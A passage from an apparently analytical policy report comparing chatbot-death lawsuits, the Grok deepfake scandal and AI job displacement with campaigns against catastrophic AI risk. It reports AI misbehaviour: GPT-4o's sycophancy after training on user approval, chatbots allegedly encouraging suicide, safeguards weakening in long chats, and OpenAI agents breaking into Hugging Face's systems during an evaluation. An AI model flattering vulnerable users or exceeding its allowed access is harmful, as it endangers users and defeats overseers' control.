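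The number of suits doesn't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. According to the petition in the coordinated cases, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly American users in August 2025. At the national rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of that size would have roughly 9,500 suicides annually even if ChatGPT had no effect. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair. Each family therefore has to prove its own case from the conversation and the circumstances. But having so many users also makes it harder for OpenAI to call such deaths unforeseeable. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million people if it had 800 million users.

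The strength of the evidence varies a lot between cases. Mathias Habib's parents say that he had no history of mental illness and that police investigators identified long, personalised philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor in his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a police file contains that finding, it would be unusually strong support from outside the family. The medical examiner attributed Bowen Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found little of her medicine in her blood. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that neither finding establishes that OpenAI was responsible. James Gates, who also sued in October 2026, says that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, but prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for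 lack of evidence.

Nelson's records might allow a better test than most. His parents say that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs and warned him of the risks, but began to answer like a doctor after GPT-4o came out in 2024. If the logs confirm this, two versions of the product responded differently to the same user, which would make it easier to blame a design decision.

OpenAI also replies that it has fixed the problem. It has introduced parental controls. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, called Nelson's death heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT he used is no longer available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan is thought to have died. But Mathias Habib's parents say that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life on 30 March, and that it alerted nobody in the 23 days before his death. By then he must have been using a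 newer model. If the allegation is true, withdrawing GPT-4o did not solve the problem, and its hurried launch can't be the whole explanation.

### How the families do as claimants

No other claimants have a more visible injury than bereaved families, who can point to a named victim, a death certificate and often a timestamped transcript. The injuries of people who survived delusions are harder for a stranger to assess, because part of the injury is what they came to believe. Many claimants are adults. Frances and Pierre describe ten plaintiffs' cases known by the end of 2025, six involving adults and four involving minors, so a campaign only about children would leave out more than half of them.

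The injuries are also easy to trace to a frontier developer when the chatbot is ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the model, ran the service and wrote the rules for when the chatbot should refuse. The main other human decision is the user's own, which OpenAI emphasises. Character.AI is a weaker target because its maker is not a frontier developer, although Google is. In the shooting cases, the harm also depended on the killer's decision. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs connect the harm more directly to OpenAI by alleging that it knew about the danger eight months before the shooting and chose not to tell the police, according to their law firm, Edelson PC. The firm adds that OpenAI has acknowledged it did not alert the police, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly.

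The families speak for themselves, but their lawyers do most of the organising. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and the Habibs have founded an organisation in their son's name. None of this depends on people who campaign about catastrophe. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law have brought many of the suits between them, while Edelson represents the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge families. The firms do not always agree. The Raines and the estate of Soelberg's mother, both Edelson clients, opposed the other families' request to coordinate the cases. When Judge Schulman appointed the lead lawyers, he told them to work together and said he would replace them if they couldn't.

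Some lawyers also say different things about AI than their clients do. Tech Justice Law's (2026) announcement of the October suits quoted Radu Lelutiu, a lawyer for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, as saying that "the AI arms race must be stopped". In the same announcement, Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, said that AI is beneficial to humanity and will help cure cancer, but asked why it has to talk to a fifteen-year-old. Someone campaigning to slow down frontier AI could fairly quote Lelutiu, but would misrepresent Habib by using his son's death to support the campaign.

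It is uncertain whether the families would still have demands after they were paid and the product was fixed. Garcia's settlement ended the case that had gone furthest on the question of speech. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which was a large part of what parents wanted. The Habibs want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified that it is safe, a demand that would remain even if they were paid.

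### How far a hurried release resembles the path to catastrophe

Advocates of action against AI catastrophe are most attracted to the claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o. The plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits say the company released it early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", a phrase MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes from their press release. Nelson's parents say that OpenAI skipped necessary tests to keep up with Google. These allegations have some support from earlier reporting. In July 2024, before any of the suits, The Washington Post reported from people inside OpenAI that safety staff had felt pressed to get through the tests in about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

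The tests in the Post's account were designed to catch catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. So the conduct the families complain about affected the precautions that matter most for preventing catastrophe. Their claims meet the standard of a shared practice, because a developer that sets a launch date to beat a rival and then fits the safety tests into the remaining time could release a far more dangerous model in the same way.

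The families' complaint about rushed safety testing overlaps less with concerns about AI catastrophe than it first appears, because the rushed tests were not ones that might have saved anyone in these cases. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o as low risk for biological and cyber misuse, and nothing in the suits contradicts that. The families say the model flattered vulnerable people and kept them engaged, which a longer bioweapons test would not have revealed. A rule that gave safety staff more time would help both the families and efforts to prevent catastrophe only if it also specified what staff had to test for. A company could also respond to the families by testing thoroughly for sycophancy while still rushing its other safety tests.

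The way the models are trained may connect these cases more closely to the risk of catastrophe. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company explained the following month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI had rewarded the model for winning approval and got behaviour it did not want. Researchers who fear losing control of AI expect the same kind of error to be much more dangerous in a capable system, which might learn to deceive the people who grade it. The comparison is specific enough to explain to a legislator. But GPT-4o was not pursuing a plan of its own, and the update cannot account for the death of Adam Raine, who died two weeks before its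 release.

After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged a second technical weakness, saying that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This might explain why a chatbot that recommends a crisis line on the first day behaves differently after several months. A person patiently trying to get help with a weapon could benefit from the same weakness.

The shooting cases resemble an AI catastrophe more closely than the suicide cases do, at least where the catastrophe involves misuse. A company that monitors conversations has to decide when a user is dangerous enough to report, whether the user has a gun or wants to make a pathogen. If OpenAI did identify the Tumbler Ridge attacker months in advance, it failed to pass on a warning, and the same failure in a biological case could lead to far more deaths. The suicide cases have more emotional force, however,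 and the people writing chatbot laws have given them more attention.

None of these comparisons covers a catastrophe that begins before a model is released. A company could lose control of a system during training or internal testing, with no customer involved. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule delaying the launch of ChatGPT products would not have prevented the break-in.

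### What the plaintiffs are asking for

Almost all the private plaintiffs want damages. The prospect of paying them gives a company a reason to be careful, but the incentive runs out when the harm is larger than the company. If a disaster has probability *p* and would do *L* dollars of harm, and the developer owns assets worth *A*, the most it can expect to pay is

$$p \times \min(L, A)$$

For a single death, *L* is far smaller than *A*, so damages can in principle match the harm, but a pandemic could cause more harm than a company can pay for. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. OpenAI's planned share sale could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, so it could pay for about a sixteenth of a disaster that size. The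 threat of a lawsuit would be even weaker if the catastrophe left no courts to hear the case.

The families also ask for changes to the product. The Raines asked for age checks, parental controls, automatic refusals and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Soha Habib's complaint that nobody warned her for 23 days supports the case for parental alerts. Alerts and age checks might save children's lives, but they don't make any step towards a catastrophe harder to take. They are also the easiest changes for OpenAI to concede, and it has already introduced some of them. The smallest concession that would satisfy most of the claimants would do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

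Independent verification is more promising. If a court barred children from using ChatGPT until an outsider had checked it, someone would have to set up an organisation to do the checking, and OpenAI would have to give that organisation access to its systems. People who campaign for action against AI catastrophe want the same arrangement for frontier models. But the checkers would at first know about adolescent psychology and nothing about pathogens, and a legislature would have to expand their remit to include catastrophic risks.

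Nelson's parents have asked the court to pause ChatGPT Health, a service that lets people upload medical records and ask for advice. Such an order would set a useful precedent that a judge can stop a frontier developer's product before it is widely used, even though this product has little to do with catastrophe. An order to destroy a model would go further. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, made the photo app Everalbum delete its facial-recognition models in 2021 because the company had misused customers' photographs. Destroying GPT-4o would probably have a limited effect, because OpenAI has already removed it from ChatGPT and has newer models that are much more capable.

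The states suing OpenAI have asked for the most. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Arkansas wants the court to stop "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented". Free Press Journal reports that the states also want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states announced these suits as a defence of children, but a campaign against catastrophic risk would make the same demands.

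This may be the best example of carry-over in the litigation, though the deaths probably did not produce it by themselves. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI, reportedly about advertising, personal data, sycophancy and the treatment of minors and the elderly. After the Hugging Face breach in July, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers about it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. By October, the lawsuits covered the agents. Most likely, harm to children gave the attorneys general a popular reason to sue and consumer laws to sue under, and the breach gave them another issue to include.

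The attorneys general probably would not hold out for those demands in a settlement. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, objecting to companies using children as "lab rats" in "a race to be the first". At the same event, West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said the suits are not meant to impede the advancement of AI. A judge may also decide that a law against misleading consumers gives him no power over how a company trains its models. If OpenAI offered money, age checks and clearer warnings, most of these officials could announce a victory. That would be substitution, because they would have traded away their demand for limits on self-improving models.

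The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the litigation to produce many internal documents, and their petition for coordination refers to terabytes of electronic data. These documents could matter more to catastrophe advocates than any formal remedy. Records of how long the safety tests took and who overruled whom would be relevant to catastrophic risk whatever the jury decided about a particular death. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach compares the state suits to those over tobacco. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, it made them open millions of pages of internal files to the public. A family that settles privately may have to leave the documents sealed. An advocate who wants them released has good reason to support the families' lawyers early and to ask whether publication could be one of the settlement terms.

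### The companion-chatbot laws

California passed the best-known law to follow the deaths, Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It applies to companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if the users might reasonably think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a procedure for handling talk of suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has a narrower law that requires a procedure for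 suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human.

These rules respond to cases like Garcia's and Raine's, and cover few of the others. SB 243 does not address the drug advice that Nelson's parents describe or the medical advice that Wan's parents describe. It does not require companies to report a user who is planning to shoot people. It also does not limit how a model is trained or require developers to test it before release, and the legislature removed an earlier draft's requirement for regular outside audits. The day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or similar dangers.

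That sequence fits the pattern of a government choosing the smaller concession, but it is not good evidence that the chatbot deaths drew attention away from catastrophic risk. Two weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the legislature had passed both bills in the same session.

Federal law has changed less. Kobach says members of Congress have submitted more than 150 bills and that the vast majority have not had a committee vote. OpenAI supports one of the pending proposals, the Kids Online Safety Act, which could require design changes to its products.

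Officials could most easily extend SB 243's reporting duty. From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The office will learn how often a chatbot detected someone in danger but not how often it failed to, and it has no power to ask what else the company found in its safety tests.

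## Targets of deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act that never took place. Until 2022, making a convincing one usually took skill, time or many photographs. Now a stranger can make one from a single picture, often free and within minutes. Politicians of every party have sympathized with the people depicted, and several governments have passed laws to protect them. Small, obscure apps produce many of these deepfakes, but in the Grok scandal of early 2026 the images came from a frontier developer's product.

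### Who the targets are

*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that women make up about 99% of the people in pornographic deepfake videos. Nobody knows how many women have been targeted. The surveys of adults in the same paper put the share who have been targets between 1.8% and 14.1%. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, found that studies often count deepfakes together with other abuse, such as the leaking of genuine photographs. People also can't report deepfakes of themselves that they don't know about.

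The most usable figure for young people comes from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, which surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and found that 6% had been targets of deepfakes. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports 36.3% for Americans aged 13 to 17.

A campaign should be wary of the higher number. The survey firm showed a consent form to 9,098 parents and only 967 agreed, so the families who took part may be unusual. Of the 936 teenagers who started the survey, 264 gave an age outside the range, which is odd for a panel recruited through parents. More than half of the final 557 also said they had used a nudification tool to make a naked image of themselves. Steel's survey dates from January 2025, before the Grok scandal, so recent events can't explain the gap either.

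The injury is easier to establish. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been targets, who described anxiety, shame and damaged family relationships. Many victims of leaked photographs describe the same, but targets of deepfakes also had to convince other people that the picture was false. Some lived with the threat that someone might share an image at any time.

### What Grok allowed

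Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok's account to put her in a bikini, and the result would appear publicly. The woman would get a notification each time, according to Lawfare. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

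Over the next nine days Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, based on 525,000 images sorted by two AI models and a selection checked by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had previously sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It judged 65% to be sexualised, which would mean about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of 23,000, though sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,500 to 27,500.

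These figures may include lawful images. The campaign group's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and SpaceDaily noted that its report did not give the number of images made without consent. But even if only one in forty of the 1.8 million showed a woman who had not agreed, that would be 45,000 images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

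X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* reports that Reuters journalists could still get sexualised images in February, even when they told the chatbot that the person had not consented.

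### Regulators and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and authorities in Britain, India and the United States opened investigations. In January, 35 attorneys general from American states and territories wrote to xAI. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* says the attorneys general acknowledged similar problems on other AI platforms but thought Grok "merits special attention", partly because xAI had designed it to produce explicit content. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, they asked xAI to make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X stop Grok from editing their pictures. The signatories came from states including Idaho, Wyoming, New York and Vermont, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

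The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, seeks penalties and a court order under the city's consumer-protection ordinance. A later proposed class action accuses xAI of training Grok on the abusive images Grok had generated, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is also suing over images of herself. According to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*, 16 plaintiffs had sued before Virginia and Oregon became the first states to do so, on 23 November 2026. By early December the press had reported no verdict in any of these cases.

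Oregon and Virginia both say Musk's AI companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). State law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per wilful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia, so the total will depend heavily on what the judges count as a violation.

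SpaceX, which bought xAI in February and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames Grok's users, saying they deliberately got around the safeguards. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. In Asato's case the company argues that obviously fictitious material cannot breach anyone's privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. The US Justice Department sided with Musk in August, arguing that only the users were to blame.

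Politicians of both parties agree on punishing users and removing images, but they agree less on holding a developer liable. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon are Democrats. Kansas signed the January letter, and its Republican attorney general later sued OpenAI, but he has not joined the states suing SpaceX.

### What the new laws require

The Take It Down Act passed the US House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is a real photograph or a convincing deepfake. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. But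 the target has to find the image before requesting its removal. The law also defines "intimate" as nudity or sexual activity, so it leaves out most of the bikini pictures. It places no duty on a company for training or releasing the model that made the image.

Britain has gone further in punishing users. The Online Safety Act had already made it an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate deepfake. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, and ministers brought that into force in February 2026, after the Grok scandal. They also promised to outlaw nudification tools. A November 2025 proposal would let approved developers and child-protection charities test whether a model can produce images of child abuse, since such a test could otherwise be a crime.

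Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. A general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

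National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can also complain or go to court. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission wrote to Apple, Google and Meta on the ban's first day to ask how they keep nudification apps off their services. The Commission's guidelines on what the ban covers are still in draft and open for comment until January 2027.

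A few American states also put duties on developers. Minnesota banned nudification services from August 2026, with fines of up to $500,000. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that xAI tried to stop the law and failed. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

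### Who caused the image

Whether a deepfake can be traced to a frontier developer depends on the tool used to make it. When someone used Grok on X, one group of companies supplied everything from the model to the platform. A typical nudify app has a much longer supply chain, which *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) maps from the developer to the user. The chain usually begins with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can download and alter it.

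| Decision | Grok on X | Typical nudify app |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | xAI | A developer of open-weight models, such as Stability AI |
| Setting or removing safeguards | xAI | Hobbyists or businesses that modify the model |
| Running the service | xAI and X | The app's owner |
| Helping users find it | X | Model-sharing sites, app stores, search engines |
| Asking for the image | The user | The user |
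| Withdrawing the tool | xAI can restrict it in days | The owner can close the app, but nobody can recall the model |

A campaign about Grok can blame a frontier developer and a famous chief executive, whereas a campaign about the apps can blame mostly small, obscure firms. X's responsibility also goes beyond Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes a wider problem with AI-generated sexual images on the site and says that X blocked his organisation's attempts to study it.

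The image itself is clear evidence of the injury, but a campaign can't show it to anyone without repeating the harm. Many targets will also want privacy more than publicity. Asato is unusual in already having a public position. Much of the organised pressure comes from prosecutors, child-protection charities and groups that campaigned against sexual abuse long before AI. They don't need help from people worried about AI catastrophe and have no obvious reason to take on that cause.

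Fixing the product would resolve many of the demands made by targets of deepfakes. If Grok reliably stopped undressing real people in images and X deleted the existing ones, xAI would have met most of what the attorneys general asked for. Copies would still circulate, and targets would still need them removed, but that claim would be against whoever hosts them.

### Which remedies could matter for catastrophe

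A 48-hour removal rule works only when the harm comes from a file that someone can take down, so it would not work against a pathogen. Bans on particular outputs are similarly limited, because a company can comply by blocking nude images without otherwise changing the model. These are also the easiest concessions for a developer to make, and X offered a version of them within about two weeks.

Duties that apply before release are more useful. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said that removing content after the harm is done is not nearly enough, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a weapon. If regulators enforce the EU ban by asking what safeguards a company had and how it tested them, they will gain experience they could apply to more dangerous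 abilities. For both harms, outsiders may need legal permission to test whether a model can do something forbidden, a problem the British testing proposal addresses.

Liability could have a broader effect, because Oregon's argument that it is unlawful to offer a product with inadequate safeguards does not depend on the harm being sexual. If a court accepts it, another attorney general could try it against a developer whose model helps people attack computer networks. But a judge could accept the argument for Grok because the abuse was so widespread and obvious, and refuse to extend it to a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Arkansas's law could not be used this way because it covers only deepfakes.

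Substitution may have occurred in the EU, where the amending law that added the nudification ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The ban's popularity may have made the delay easier to defend. But I don't think the delay does much to weaken protection against catastrophe, because the postponed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

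### The argument about open weights

Some researchers think deepfakes show what will happen when anyone can download a much more dangerous model. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with open weights in August 2022. Users could switch off its filter for sexual content by editing the code. Within months, hobbyists had made versions that specialised in pornography and tools that could copy a real person's likeness from three to five photographs. Dozens of nudify apps followed.

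*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. It finds the same weakness in text models, and people have already retrained thousands of them to remove their safeguards. Enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any open model. Developers also can't recall an open model after releasing it. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The paper cites estimates that open models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. If a closed model becomes able to help with biological weapons, an open one might do so about a year later, and anyone could retrain it to stop refusing.

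This is a shared technical failure, so it passes the shared-cause test better than anything else about deepfakes. But Grok is a poor example of it. xAI ran the image tool itself, so the weights were closed in the relevant sense, and it was able to cut the number of images once it decided to. Nudify apps are a better example for a campaigner who wants restrictions on open weights, although they are less well known as defendants than Grok's maker.

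The main reply is that deepfakes and AI catastrophe need different policies. Kamachee and colleagues unintentionally support this reply with their best evidence that safeguards work. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Kamachee and colleagues later found 186 pornographic variants of that model on Civitai, the main site for sharing such models, compared with 37,075 for the first version. These counts overstate the effect of filtering because few people used the second version at all. The ratio of pornographic to ordinary variants fell only from 0.49 to 0.20. Users complained about the filtering, and the company appears to have gone back to training on sexual content in its next model.

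Even so, fewer tools probably means fewer victims, especially since many people who make deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. A safeguard that deters most of them does a lot of good, but one against pandemics has to stop even the most determined and capable people, and 186 modified models that could help design a pathogen would be a disaster.

The technical fixes also differ. Removing pornography from training data doesn't change what a model knows about viruses. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific fields can keep a text model ignorant of them fairly durably, although one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. They report that filtering out simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, seems to hold up less well. Kamachee and colleagues don't want to prohibit powerful open models, which they value for research and for spreading power more widely, but someone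 who fears catastrophe may want to prohibit the most capable ones.

I think the reply is right about filters and bans but weaker on testing. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular open video models and found that none of the developers reported testing what their models could do after being retrained for harm. A rule requiring this test before release would suit both causes if it covered weapons and cyberattacks as well as sexual images. A law written only for deepfakes would probably cover image and video generators but not the text models that could help someone build a weapon.

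## Workers displaced by AI

Workers who lose their jobs to AI usually can't prove that AI was the reason, whereas the target of a deepfake can show a court the picture. The employer may also have been cutting costs or preparing for a recession. Economists also struggle to separate AI's effect from other causes when they study whole occupations. Some think AI has made it harder for young people to get certain office jobs, while others blame remote work. Neither side has found the mass unemployment that much of the public expects.

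### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could take over, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap between them is

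$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because young workers left or lost exposed jobs more often than before. If AI is to blame, the typical injured person is therefore a graduate who never received an offer. She has no dismissal letter and may not know that the job would once have existed. There may be exceptions, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs have risen among graduates in exposed occupations.

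Some details point to AI as the cause. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly asked the chatbot Claude to do a task for them, and did not appear where people mostly used it to help with their own work. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper based on government records, found a similar decline in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Employment of workers in their early twenties fell there by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because employers hired less.

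But the ADP result weakens when education is taken into account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had grown about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. After they allowed for interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 8 points, with a margin of error from 19 points less growth to 3 points more. The share of graduates accounted for most of the change. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may do most of its damage there because it is good at what people learn from textbooks. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused it.

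### The remote-work explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have mistaken the effects of remote work on hiring for the effects of AI. New employees are harder to supervise and teach from a distance, so companies that go remote have a reason to hire people who already know the job. Occupations that suit remote work also tend to be exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77).

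In a study of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, taken separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When the researchers included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero. The study covered only the balance between junior and senior hiring, so it does not rule out large effects of AI on employment.

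The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the decline, though it could have prolonged it. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work contributed first and AI second, because remote work had already put junior office tasks into a form a machine could read.

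Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, but it reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. Both teams may be right, because Brynjolfsson's team counted employees up to the middle of 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measured who got hired up to 2025, when AI systems were less capable.

Unemployment figures give the AI explanation less support. Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites Fairlie and Wu, who found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. EPI's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although their jobs are much less exposed to AI. In a working paper described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026), Joshua Mask found no consistent harm in exposed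 occupations. None of this contradicts a 19% gap, since a graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a warehouse counts as employed.

Freelancers may have a more convincing individual case, since they sell what chatbots produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. A freelancer with years of invoices could at least show when the orders stopped.

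### Why employers' explanations are unreliable

Employers sometimes announce that AI is the reason for a layoff, though this may not settle whether AI caused it. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts these announcements in the United States. Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026) reports that the share of job cuts blamed on AI rose from 7% in January 2026 to nearly 40% in May. By then, employers had blamed AI for 87,714 job cuts that year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

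The rise did not last. The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reports that by October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the main reason given for the year's cuts. In November, employers announced 75,321 cuts and blamed AI for 28% of them, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German investors' summary of the same report, gives 142,393 AI-related cuts for the first eleven months. That implies about 9,000 a month since May, roughly half the rate of the first five months. Total announced cuts were also 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with AI adding a wave of layoffs to the others.

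Companies have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors like to hear that a company is adopting AI, and blaming AI sounds better than admitting to having hired too many people. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) gives the extreme case of Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose by about 600% after it announced a move from footwear to AI. Outlook Business quotes Fabian Stephany, an Oxford labour researcher, who suspects that many companies are using AI as an excuse.

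Employers can also have reasons not to admit that AI contributed to layoffs, particularly to a government. In March 2025 New York added a box to its official layoff form for employers to tick if automation had contributed, and no employer ticked it in the first few months. If a law made companies pay extra for replacing people with AI, many more would blame their layoffs on the economy.

Some layoffs are connected to AI less directly, because technology companies have cut staff partly to pay for data centres and chips. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that "the money for those roles" is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the individual jobs. A programmer dismissed for this reason has lost her job to AI spending even if no AI system can do her work, and her former employer may be a frontier developer.

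### Public fear of job losses

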